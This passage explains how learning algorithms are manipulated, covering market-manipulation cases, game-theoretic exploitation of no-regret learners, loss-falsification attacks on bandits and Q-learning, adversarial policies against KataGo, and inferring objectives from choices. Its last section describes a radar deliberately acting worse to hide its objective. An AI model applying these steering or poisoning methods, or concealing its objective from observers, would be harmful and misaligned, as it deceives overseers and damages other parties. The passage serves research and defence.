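The authorities treated these cases differently, partly because they applied different laws. FERC's rule against manipulation covers any intentional conduct that works as a fraud in the sale of electricity. Its staff concluded that JPMorgan's bids were deceptive because they "falsely appeared economic" to the software. JPMorgan's unit expected to lose money at market prices and bid to trigger make-whole payments, which existed to protect plants that bid in good faith. When California's market monitor asked about the bids, the traders said they wanted the software to choose their plants and to respond to the second auction, but did not mention make-whole payments.

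JPMorgan's energy bids in California stayed within the permitted price range, but under FERC's approach, bids can be manipulative without breaking a specific market rule. FERC reasons that nobody can list every possible scheme in advance, and that a regulator limited to such a list could only act against schemes it already knew about. The 20-hour minimum running time in Michigan was a simpler case, because the plant's real minimum was four hours and the unit's own compliance staff had written that the longer figure broke the rules. JPMorgan settled, so no court decided whether FERC was right about these strategies.

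In Norway, two traders argued that working out how an algorithm would react was not manipulation, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. A district court convicted them in 2010, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days, and ordered them to forfeit 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court.

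On 2 May 2012, Norway's Supreme Court held that the trades met the legal definition of market manipulation because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. The definition applied even though the trades were real and the prices lasted only minutes. The court cited an EU case in which a trader kept a share's price artificially low for one second, bought 4,350 shares, and gained almost 10% when the price recovered.

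The judges also recognised that this definition, read literally, would outlaw ordinary trading. An investor who wants many shares may place a series of small orders to keep the price from rising. That misleads other traders about demand, but it happens on exchanges every day and nobody prosecutes it. The court therefore had to decide whether the law was meant to punish what the two traders had done.

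Three of the five judges voted to acquit, and the lead judge did so with some doubt. She accepted that the traders had clearly intended to move the price and had no worthy purpose. She counted in their favour that experts and other market participants considered the practice acceptable, and that the traders had acted openly without giving false information. They were also small traders, and their purchases caused only brief price swings. She added that a firm like Timber Hill might reasonably choose a program that some traders can exploit, because a better program could cost more than the losses. She was reluctant to use criminal penalties to stop other investors from adapting to such a program.

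The two dissenting judges saw no legitimate purpose in creating an artificial price only to profit from it. They rejected the comparison with an ordinary bad trader, who would soon notice the losses and stop. A robot would repeat its mistake until the people responsible for it found out, so the traders could keep going for months. The dissenters thought the traders should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator. They also questioned whether only Timber Hill was affected, since a manager at the bank DnB NOR had complained to the exchange several times and the price swings had affected some of the bank's products.

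In the Ethereum case, US prosecutors relied on general fraud law. They charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* announced in May 2024. Each count carried up to 20 years in prison. In November 2025 the jury could not agree on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial. She acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, ending the case without a second trial.

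Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. Chowdhary reports that Clarke found the header's two false fields, an obvious candidate for such a statement, "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay released the block without checking them. According to Flashbots, the zeros in those fields instead caused the network to reject the relay's block as invalid, which left the brothers' block without a rival.

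The setting also counted in the brothers' favour. Clarke described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). She wrote that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). JPMorgan and the Norwegian traders, by contrast, operated in markets with rules against manipulation.

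Clarke compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in 2022. A court overturned the jury's verdict against Eisenberg in May 2025 because prosecutors had not proved a false statement to support the wire fraud conviction and had not sufficiently linked the trading to New York (Nawaday, Swaney and Ghelardi, 2025, *Traditional Venue Theories May Not Encompass Crypto Fraud*).

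Neither ruling makes such trading lawful in general. Clarke decided only whether the evidence could support the charges, and left open whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke some other law. But her reasoning leaves operators outside regulated markets in a weak position, because the lack of a check that let the brothers see inside the block also made it harder to convict them of fraud.

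## Systems that learn from their results

In the Norwegian case, the dissenting judges pointed out that a trading robot repeats a losing pattern until the people responsible for it notice. A program that learns from its results can drop a losing pattern by itself. But its choices then depend on a record of past results that anyone who deals with the program can influence. For example, a carrier might lose money on a month of cheap trips, then earn it back from a dispatching program that still favours it.

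Game theorists have worked out how much an attacker can gain from such a plan, and the amount depends on the program's objective and its type of learning algorithm.

### Regret and mean-based learners

Suppose a dispatcher chooses between two carriers every day for 100 days and pays 9,500 in total. Using the first carrier every day would have cost 9,200, and using the second would have cost 9,800. The dispatcher's *regret* is 300, the gap between its own result and the result of the best single choice in hindsight. In general, let r(a, t) be the payoff that action a would have brought in round t. The regret is then

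(highest total of r(a, t) for any single action a) − (total payoff the algorithm received)

A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero. For example, if the regret over T rounds is 2√T, the average regret per round is 0.2 over 100 rounds and 0.002 over a million.

This guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the payoffs, but it treats the sequence of payoffs as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the opponent would have behaved if the learner had chosen differently.

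Many common no-regret algorithms are also *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total is far below another's. An action's total is what it would have earned if the learner had chosen it in every round so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines the property using a small number γ and the number of rounds T. If an action's total trails another's by more than γT, the algorithm chooses it with probability at most γ. With 1,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, an action that trails by more than 10 has at most a 1% chance of being chosen.

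Multiplicative weights is a well-known example. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η sets how strongly past results count. With η = 0.1, an action whose total is 50 below the highest is less than 1% as likely to be chosen as the action with the highest total.

### The Stackelberg value

The *Stackelberg value* of a game is the most a player can earn by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, when the other player chooses its best response. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the game, an attacker can average almost this much per round against any no-regret learner.

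The attacker plays the mixture in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner's only best response is the one the attacker wants. Any other response then gives the learner a lower expected payoff, so a no-regret learner can choose other responses only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The attacker has to know the learner's payoffs, which amounts to knowing its objective, but doesn't need to know the details of the algorithm.

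An attacker that also knows the learner is mean-based can sometimes earn more. Deng and colleagues show this with the game below, where each cell gives the attacker's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Attacker plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The 0.1 stands for √γ, which gets smaller as the game gets longer.)

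The attacker profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But the learner's best response to Bottom is Mid, which gives the attacker a payoff of −2. If the attacker commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Mid. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right, and always 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

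### Leading a learner in two phases

Against a mean-based learner, the attacker can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The table shows the learner's record over 1,000 rounds. For simplicity, this learner always chooses the action with the highest total.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
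| 100 | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 560 | −10 | −440 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 990 | −440 | −10 | 0 | Right |

The attacker earns nothing during the first 500 rounds, but it gives Left a small lead and puts Mid far behind. When the attacker switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within about 50 rounds, and Right takes over with a total of 0. Mid is now the best choice in every round and gains 1 each time, but it needs all 500 remaining rounds to make up its deficit, so it catches up only as the game ends.

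The attacker earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of 900. This averages 0.9 per round over the whole game, whose Stackelberg value is 0. In longer games with a smaller bonus for Left, the average approaches 1. A real mean-based learner may choose either action when two totals are close, which reduces the attacker's payoff a little further, but the same plan works against every mean-based learner.

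The attacker does need to know roughly how long the game will last. If play continued past round 1,000, Mid would take the lead and the attacker would lose 2 per round. The attacker also needs to be the main influence on the record. A carrier that handles only a tenth of a dispatcher's jobs would find it much harder to ruin a rival option's total.

### Selling to a buyer that learns

The same idea works in auctions. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) describes a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues. A seller repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer, who chooses bids with Exp3, a no-regret algorithm that uses only the payoff of each action it takes. The seller can design the auctions so that its income comes arbitrarily close to the items' full value to the buyer.

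Suppose the item is worth 40 to the buyer in half the rounds and 100 in the other half, and only the buyer knows which. A fixed price of 100 earns the seller 50 per round on average, and a fixed price of 40 earns 40. The item is worth 70 on average, so a seller who exploits the buyer's learning algorithm could earn almost 70 per round and leave the buyer with almost no gain.

In *Mean-Based Algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) explain that the seller starts with low prices, so high bids bring the buyer large gains and build up a good record. The seller then raises prices, and the buyer keeps bidding high because the old gains still count in its totals. Shops do something similar with introductory offers, but a person can see that the offer has ended and stop buying.

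### Learners that limit the attacker

In the 1,000-round game, the learner earns 50 from Left in the first half, loses that 50 after the switch, and then gets 0 from Right for the remaining rounds, for a total of 0. Playing only Right or only Mid would also have earned 0, so the learner's regret is zero even though the attacker earned 900.

A stricter measure, *swap regret*, does detect the problem. For each action separately, it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing that action with another every time it was used. The learner played Right in 450 rounds, and Mid would have yielded 1 more in each of them, so the learner's swap regret is 450.

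Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Across all the rounds in which the learner plays a particular action, the attacker's actions form a mixture. The learner's action must be close to a best response to that mixture, or the learner would have large swap regret. By definition, the attacker cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value when the learner plays a best response to the attacker's mixture.

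Known methods can convert a no-regret algorithm into one with this stronger guarantee. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner with only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. It also applies in zero-sum games. But the attacker can still earn the Stackelberg value, which is often more than it would get if neither side could commit.

### Predictability without regret

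Durmann and Kleber, writing in June 2026, defend mean-based learning against results like these. They confirm that a mean-based learner's average regret approaches zero in the game devised by Deng and colleagues, and argue that such learners are better described as "predictable" than as exploitable. An opponent can use the mean-based property to predict what an algorithm will do next, whereas regret measures how well it has done. They also point to studies of pricing and contracts in which both the learner and the opponent planning around it gained.

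Some mean-based learners have high regret. In one of Durmann and Kleber's examples, the first of two actions starts with a payoff of ½, and after that the two actions alternate, with one yielding 1 and the other 0. An algorithm that strictly follows the leader always picks the action that had the higher payoff in the previous round, so it earns almost nothing. Either action alone would have earned about 500 over 1,000 rounds. But Durmann and Kleber also give a version of Exp3 that is both mean-based and no-regret, so a mean-based algorithm may or may not be no-regret.

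An algorithm that receives only the payoffs of its own choices cannot follow the leader that strictly, because it has to keep trying actions that seem worse to detect whether any of them has improved. Durmann and Kleber prove that for these learners γ cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. Their choices are therefore harder to predict precisely from the mean-based property, especially early on.

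The distinction is fair, but it gives an operator little reassurance. In the 1,000-round game, the learner did as well as it would have by repeating any single action, yet it took the action the attacker wanted in 450 rounds. An operator that tracked only regret would not have detected a problem.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

The two-phase plan is simple because Deng and colleagues designed the game for it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) showed that finding a near-optimal plan can be extremely hard in general, even for an attacker that knows both sides' payoffs and the exact learning rule.

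If a planning method's running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the game and the number of rounds, the method cannot guarantee to come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

Assos and colleagues proved a weaker result in 2024. For a learner that always best-responds to the whole history, they showed only that finding the exact best plan is hard, and the second-best plan might earn just one unit less in total. A 2025 paper extended the hardness result to multiplicative weights, with a loss in every round. The new result covers every mean-based learner whose γ falls fast enough, and it holds even if the attacker can choose a random mixture in each round.

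The proof constructs a game in which the attacker can earn a lot only by finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them. This is a known hard problem, and even a rough approximation to the largest such set is hard to find. The attacker can "activate" a point, which makes a particular response attractive to the learner, and then collect a reward each time the learner gives that response. For every link, the learner also has an alarm action, which becomes attractive if the attacker activates the points at both ends. The learner then switches to the alarm, and the rewards stop.

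This result gives operators limited protection. It concerns the worst case, in games built to prove it, where the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. It also concerns near-optimal plans, and an attacker may be satisfied with a much less effective one. A computer can find the Stackelberg strategy efficiently when it knows both sides' payoffs, and a seller who starts with low prices and then raises them need not solve a hard problem.

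In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an attacker can plan easily but has less to gain. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if the attacker chooses its best action against the learner's current probabilities in each round, its total payoff will fall short of the best plan's by no more than the learner's regret. Suppose the learner has three actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the learner uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.1. Bounds from Assos and colleagues imply that over 1,000 rounds the attacker can earn at most about 61 more than it could secure against a perfect opponent, or 0.06 per round. Most commercial dealings are not zero-sum; for example, a carrier and its customer can both profit from a delivery.

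### Falsifying the results

So far, the attacker has influenced the learner only by making real moves in a game. An attacker that can change the results the learner receives can do more. Fake product reviews and automated ad clicks do this to systems that learn from user behaviour.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) studies learners that choose repeatedly from a set of options and see only the loss from the option they chose. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. The attacker wants the learner to choose a particular target option. The attacker sees each choice and its loss, and can replace the loss with any number between 0 and 1 before the learner receives it.

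In the basic attack, the attacker leaves the loss alone when the learner chooses the target and changes it to 1, the maximum, when the learner chooses anything else. This makes the target appear to be the best option, so a no-regret learner must choose it in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The attacker therefore intervenes less and less often as the learner settles on the target.

This version works when the target's real loss always stays some distance below the maximum. If the target's loss is at the maximum, the attacker also has to reduce it slightly. To decide how much, the attacker needs an upper limit on how fast the learner's regret grows, but does not need to know which algorithm the learner uses. A better learner is easier to steer this way because it abandons seemingly bad options sooner.

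Ma and Zhou tested the attacks over a million rounds with two options, the target and another that never caused any loss. They attacked Exp3 and ExpRb, a version of Exp3 designed to tolerate a fixed total amount of tampering. The tampering columns give the average change to the loss per round.

| Learner | Target chosen when its loss is 0.5 | Tampering | Target chosen when its loss is 1 | Tampering |
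|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3, no attack | 1.5% | 0 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 0.01 | 92.4% | 0.11 |
| ExpRb, expecting total tampering of 1,000 | 98.3% | 0.02 | 89.7% | 0.14 |
| ExpRb, expecting about 16,000 | 89.7% | 0.10 | 66.5% | 0.36 |
| ExpRb, expecting about 250,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 | 50.7% | 0.51 |

The attack takes time to work. When the target's loss was 0.5, Exp3 chose it only 81.5% of the time over 1,000 rounds, and the attacker had to change losses by an average of 0.19 per round.

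ExpRb resisted attacks better when its allowance for tampering was larger, but the attacker exceeded that allowance in every test. With an allowance of 1,000, for example, total tampering reached about 17,000 in the easier case. Even with the largest allowance, ExpRb chose the worst possible option about half the time. Raising the allowance also weakens its guarantee of low regret.

A system with low regret can still be steered. Ma and Zhou describe a recommendation system with two products that users click equally often. One seller wants the system to show only its own product. If the seller succeeds, the system gets as many clicks as before and has no regret, but the other seller loses all its exposure.

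In these experiments, the attacker sits between the learner and its results and can change any of those results. A real seller usually controls only some of the feedback, such as reviews from its own accounts. Ma and Zhou suggest coupons as a realistic example, because they make a product more attractive without requiring access to the system, although a coupon is a real benefit to the buyer and costs the seller money.

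### Imposing a policy through a few states

A dispatcher's choice may also affect the situation it faces next, since a van sent north in the morning cannot collect a parcel in the south at noon. Programs that learn to make linked decisions often use *Q-learning*. The program estimates the total future cost of each possible action in each situation, or *state*, giving less weight to later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost one step later counts for 90% as much. The program's policy is to take the action with the lowest estimate in each state.

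*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) analyses an attacker that falsifies the costs such a program receives. The paper assumes that the attacker always reports the same false cost for the same state and action, so the program's estimates settle. If every false cost is within B of the true one, each estimate shifts by at most B / (1 − discount factor), which is 10B when the discount factor is 0.9.

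This gives a minimum size for a successful attack. Suppose the estimated future cost of the program's best action in some state is 6 lower than that of the action the attacker wants. To change the choice, the attacker must close that gap, so at least one of the two estimates must move by 3 or more. At least one false cost must therefore differ from the true cost by 0.3 or more.

Huang and Zhu give a condition under which an attacker who can falsify costs in only a few states can impose a chosen policy in every state, whatever the true costs are. In each state where the attacker cannot falsify costs, the chosen action must differ from the alternatives in how often it later leads to the falsified states. There must also be one set of false costs that makes those differences favour the chosen action everywhere. The attacker can then scale up the false costs until they outweigh the true ones.

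Suppose a program sends a van from a depot each morning on a northern or a southern run, and the van then returns. The northern run costs 10 and the southern run costs 4, but an attacker can falsify the cost recorded in the north. If the attacker changes it to 3, the program learns to send the van north, even though the attacker never altered a record at the depot. Now suppose the program also chooses between a diesel van that costs 5 a day and an electric one that costs 7, and both can make either run. The choice of van doesn't affect where it goes, so no false cost in the north can make the electric van look cheaper than the diesel one.

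The condition depends on the discount factor and on how actions lead from one state to another, so the attacker needs a model of the program's environment to check whether the condition holds. The bandit attack did not need such a model, but in that attack the attacker could change the result of every choice.

### Planning for the worst case

One defence is to choose the action with the best result in the worst case, allowing for tampering. Suppose the dispatcher's records show an average cost of 80 per job for one carrier and 90 for another. The first carrier files its own delivery reports, which could understate the cost by up to 20. The company's own scanners supply the second carrier's figures, which could be wrong by at most 2. In the worst case, the first carrier costs 100 and the second 92, so the dispatcher picks the second.

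This choice guarantees that the company pays no more than 92 per job on average, but if the first carrier was honest, the company pays about 10 more than necessary. The guarantee also depends on assuming a realistic limit on tampering, and the ExpRb results show how a learner can fail when an attacker exceeds that limit.

For linked decisions, the allowance has to be larger. With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs falsified by up to B, each estimate could be wrong by up to 10B. The program's preferred action is certain to be the best one only if it leads by more than 20B. If B is 0.3, any lead of 6 or less could result from tampering.

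A similar approach works against an opponent that manipulates the record through real moves. Assos and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game, a learner can hold its opponent to the value of the game by always playing the strategy with the best worst-case result. Because this strategy doesn't depend on the opponent's past moves, the opponent can't use them to steer the learner, but the learner also can't take advantage of an opponent that plays badly.

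Other parties can learn a worst-case rule and plan around it, as they can with any decision rule. If the second carrier knows the dispatcher adds 20 to its rival's figure and only 2 to its own, it can raise its price from 90 to 97 and still win every job.

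## What an attacker has to know, and how behaviour reveals it

The attacker described by Deng and colleagues can earn the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner because it knows the learner's payoffs and can work out from them how the learner will respond. Real attackers rarely have that information. A carrier may guess that a dispatching program weighs price against punctuality without knowing how much a late delivery counts.

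Some attackers can do without knowledge of the system's objectives. Ma and Zhou's attacker falsified the learner's losses, so it barely needed to know the real ones. An attacker that can make only ordinary moves has to find out how the system responds, which is much harder with some systems than others.

### Two payoff tables that look the same

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, asked whether an attacker that doesn't initially know the learner's payoffs can learn them during the game and still average the Stackelberg value. They proved that no method works against every no-regret learner. The attacker can fail even when it knows that the learner has one of only two possible payoff tables.

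Their proof uses the game below, with one small payoff set here to 0.1.

| Attacker plays | Learner plays | Attacker's payoff | Learner's payoff, version 1 | Learner's payoff, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top | Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In version 1, Right always gives the learner a higher payoff, so the most the attacker can earn is 0.1 per round, by playing Bottom. In version 2, the learner's best response is Left against Top and Right against Bottom. If the attacker commits to playing Top and Bottom half the time each, Left and Right are equally good for the learner, and the attacker earns 0.5 per round when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.1 in version 1 and 0.5 in version 2.

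Suppose the learner plays Right every time in both versions. An attacker that does well in version 1 must play Bottom in almost every round. In version 2 it sees the same behaviour, so it makes the same moves and earns about 100 over 1,000 rounds, when it could have earned about 500. The learner has almost no regret in either version, because Right is the best response to Bottom in both.

The attacker can't rely on a short test of playing Top to see whether the learner switches to Left, because regret compares the learner with the best single action over the whole game. After 20 rounds of Top and 980 of Bottom, that action is still Right, so the learner can play Right throughout the test. To force a response, the attacker would have to play Top for so long that it gave up a fixed share of its earnings in version 1. If the attacker does play Top that often, the learner switches to an ordinary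 no-regret algorithm, which keeps its regret low against any opponent.

This is a worst-case result, because the learner in the proof is designed for one particular attacker and uses that attacker's payoffs to decide when to switch. A commercial pricing program is unlikely to work like that. The attacker could steer the learner in both versions if it knew which table applied, so the obstacle is discovering the learner's objective. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar cite an earlier result in which an attacker learns the payoffs of learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of the game as well as in total.

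### A map of responses is enough

The attacker needs to know the learner's best response to each strategy the attacker might commit to, but not the exact payoffs. In version 2, the best response is Left if the attacker plays Top more than half the time, and Right if less than half. Many payoff tables produce the same best responses. For example, doubling every payoff leaves them unchanged, and so does adding a bonus that the learner receives whatever it chooses.

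An attacker needs only approximate knowledge of the learner's best responses if it leaves a safety margin. The most profitable strategy usually lies on a border, where the learner is indifferent between two actions. Suppose the attacker knows only that the border lies somewhere between 48% and 52%. If it plays Top 53% of the time, the learner's best response is certainly Left, and the attacker earns 0.47 per round. If it plays Top 49% of the time, the best response is in fact Right, and the attacker earns about 0.05.

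A strategy very close to the border is also slow to work, because the learner loses little by choosing the wrong action. When the attacker plays Top 53% of the time, the learner loses an average of 0.06 each time it plays Right. A learner with a total regret of 60 could therefore play Right in as many as 1,000 rounds. At 51%, the loss falls to 0.02 and the limit rises to 3,000 rounds. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that an attacker can balance these drawbacks so that its average payoff approaches the Stackelberg value, provided it can draw an accurate enough map in a small share of the rounds.

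They give two cases in which the learner's behaviour reveals the map. In the first, the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have done better against the attacker's last move. Each shift shows which side of the border that move was on, so the attacker can halve the uncertain range with each test. Ten tests narrow it from 100 percentage points to about 0.1. It is not known whether a similar method works for learners with more than two actions.

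In the second case, the attacker knows the learner's updating formula and step size. Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.1, and its probability of playing Left rises from 50% to 52.5% after the attacker plays Top. Left's payoff must then have been about 1 higher than Right's. The attacker can try each of its actions in turn, and repeat them to average out any noise.

Both methods use the learner's probabilities as well as its past actions. A carrier that sees only which van arrives would have to estimate those probabilities from many deliveries. But neither method requires the attacker to know the objective in advance, because an attacker who knows how the learner changes its behaviour can recover the part of the objective that matters.

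### Paying to find out

An outsider who can pay the learner has a much easier task. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a "principal" who watches learners play a game and can pay each one based on its action. They show that the principal can discover the payoffs of any no-regret learners without knowing which algorithms they use.

The obvious method, raising the payment for a less favoured action until the learner switches to it, can fail because old payments still count in the learner's record. A learner with a good record may take a long time to respond, or may respond to an offer the principal has already withdrawn.

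In the researchers' method, the principal instead adjusts the payments after each round, slightly lowering the one for the action the learner favours and raising the others so that the total stays the same. Suppose a dispatcher's objective gives carrier A a value of 0.6 and carrier B a value of 0.2. The principal first offers 1 for either choice. The dispatcher favours A, so A's payment falls and B's rises. Over many rounds, the payments average about 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, which makes both choices worth 1.4. The difference of 0.4 between the payments equals the difference between the carriers' values.

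In the game with two payoff tables, the learner could hide its payoffs by always playing Right. A no-regret dispatcher can't do the same here by always choosing A, because the payment for B would rise towards 2 and the dispatcher's regret would grow in every round.

Halving the error in this knowledge takes about four times as many rounds, and no method can avoid that. In the example, the principal also pays around 1 per round, which is more than either carrier is worth to the dispatcher. With several learners, the principal must also send private recommendations and pay learners to follow them, so that the others keep their behaviour fixed while it studies one.

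Once the principal has estimated the payoffs, it can steer the learners towards the outcome it wants. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the principal's average result, after payments, approaches the best that a fully informed principal could guarantee. Their upper bound on the shortfall shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

A carrier could try something similar by varying its rebates and watching how many jobs it wins. That would work only if the dispatcher counted rebates as savings and the carrier could see which rival won each job it lost.

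### A known objective and an unknown weakness

Everyone knows that the objective of a program playing the board game Go is to win, but that knowledge alone did not help people beat the best programs.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But it had trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict its reply. In NIST's terms, this is grey-box access.

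The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a new attacker, which learned to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then captured. Training this second attacker took less than 14% of KataGo's training compute.

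KataGo plays better when it examines more possible positions before each move, as the table shows.

| Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early pass | None beyond the current one | 99.9% |
| Early pass, with an approximate prediction of KataGo's replies | 8 | 15% |
| Early pass, with an exact simulation of KataGo's replies | 8 | 88% |
| Ring capture, against KataGo with the new rule | None beyond the current one | 100% |
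| Ring capture, against KataGo with the new rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring capture | 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The attackers were much weaker and lost even to amateurs. They beat KataGo only by exploiting particular mistakes it made.

At eight positions per move, the attacker's win rate rose from 15% to 88% when it simulated KataGo's replies exactly. It had the same training and knew the same objective both times, so the gain came from predicting KataGo more accurately.

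The ring attack also won games against other strong Go programs without further training. Human experts learned the strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help. Attackers needed access to KataGo and a great deal of computing to find the weakness, but not to exploit it.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) shows how much an attacker gains by adapting to a new target. The researchers built a professional-level Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The original ring attacker won 2.5% of its games against this program, about the same as against some other programs. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78%, even though the program was harder to beat in this second test because it examined 65,536 positions per move instead of 512.

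None of these defences removed the weakness. The rule against early passing stopped only the first attack, and Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained specifically against their attack. The result for the vision transformer suggests that the cause is either the way these programs learn, by playing against themselves, or something common to neural networks.

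Newer attacks on other game-playing models also rely on predicting the target's replies. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examines models that continue a sequence of board-game moves. In one attack, the attacker chooses the legal move that maximises the probability the model gives to any single illegal reply. The attacker therefore needs the model's response probabilities.

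KataGo loses these games because it sometimes fails to choose the move that best serves its objective. An attacker who knows the objective can work out how a perfect player would respond, but not where KataGo goes wrong. The Timber Hill robot and the language-model routers had similar weaknesses, which an attacker could not have inferred from their objectives.

The objective can be enough when an attacker benefits from the correct response, as with the false queues reported to a traffic controller.

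### Recovering an objective from choices

An attacker that does not know the objective may be able to infer it from the system's past choices. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. One approach comes from economics, where a *utility function* assigns higher numbers to outcomes that a decision maker prefers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains how to recover such a function using a theorem Sydney Afriat published in 1967.

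Suppose a delivery company's program spends 120 a day on van hours and bicycle hours. An observer knows the prices and sees what the program buys.

| Day | Price of a van hour | Price of a bicycle hour | Purchase | Cost at day 1 prices | Cost at day 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 4 van hours, 4 bicycle hours | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 9 van hours, 2 bicycle hours | 200 | 120 |

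On day 2 the program could have repeated its first purchase for 100, but it bought something else. If it was maximising a utility function, the second purchase must have had the higher utility. Its choice on day 1 is consistent with this, because the second purchase would have cost 200 that day.

Afriat's theorem extends this reasoning to any number of observations. Let bₖ be the purchase on day k, pₖ · b the cost of a purchase b at that day's prices, and uₖ the utility of bₖ. Let λₖ be a positive number that converts money into utility on day k. The choices are consistent with maximising some utility function, in which more of either good is always better, exactly when there are numbers that satisfy

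uₛ ≤ uₖ + λₖ × (pₖ · bₛ − pₖ · bₖ) for every pair of days k and s

In the example, the two inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ + 80λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂

If both values of λ are 1, the second purchase must have between 20 and 80 more utility than the first. One solution is u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 50. The theorem also gives a utility function that fits the data. For any purchase b, it is the lowest value, across all the days k, of

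uₖ + λₖ × (pₖ · b − pₖ · bₖ)

The function in the example is therefore the smaller of 20v + 10c − 120 and 10v + 15c − 70, where v is the number of van hours and c is the number of bicycle hours.

Some choices fail the test. Suppose the program had bought 5 van hours and 2 bicycle hours on day 1, then 8 bicycle hours and no van hours on day 2. Each purchase would have cost only 80 on the other day, so each would need a higher utility than the other, and no utility function of this kind could explain both choices.

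Two observations are also enough for a rough prediction. Suppose that on day 3 a van hour costs 16 and a bicycle hour costs 12. The program could repeat its day 1 purchase for 112, so if it buys something else, it must prefer that. If it spends its full 120, any purchase with 3 van hours or fewer would also have been affordable on day 1, when the program chose something else. The observer can therefore rule those purchases out and expect the program to buy more than 3 and up to 7.5 van hours. More observations at different prices usually narrow the range.

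The method finds a set of possible utility functions but does not identify which one the program uses. It also requires the observer to know the prices and the budget, and the program to choose its best option every time. A program that learns from past totals might keep buying van hours after their price rises, and could then fail the test even though it has an objective.

### Acting slightly worse to hide an objective

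Krishnamurthy applies this method to radars that adjust how they track targets. A drone can fly different manoeuvres and record how the radar divides its effort among targets. The manoeuvres change how much the effort spent on each target counts against the radar's overall limit, just as prices change how much each purchase counts against a budget. If the drone's operator can infer the radar's utility function, they can predict the radar's behaviour and jam it more effectively.

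Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*, proposed that the radar deliberately make slightly worse choices so that its real utility function almost fails Afriat's test. An observer would then have less reason to pick that function over the other candidates.

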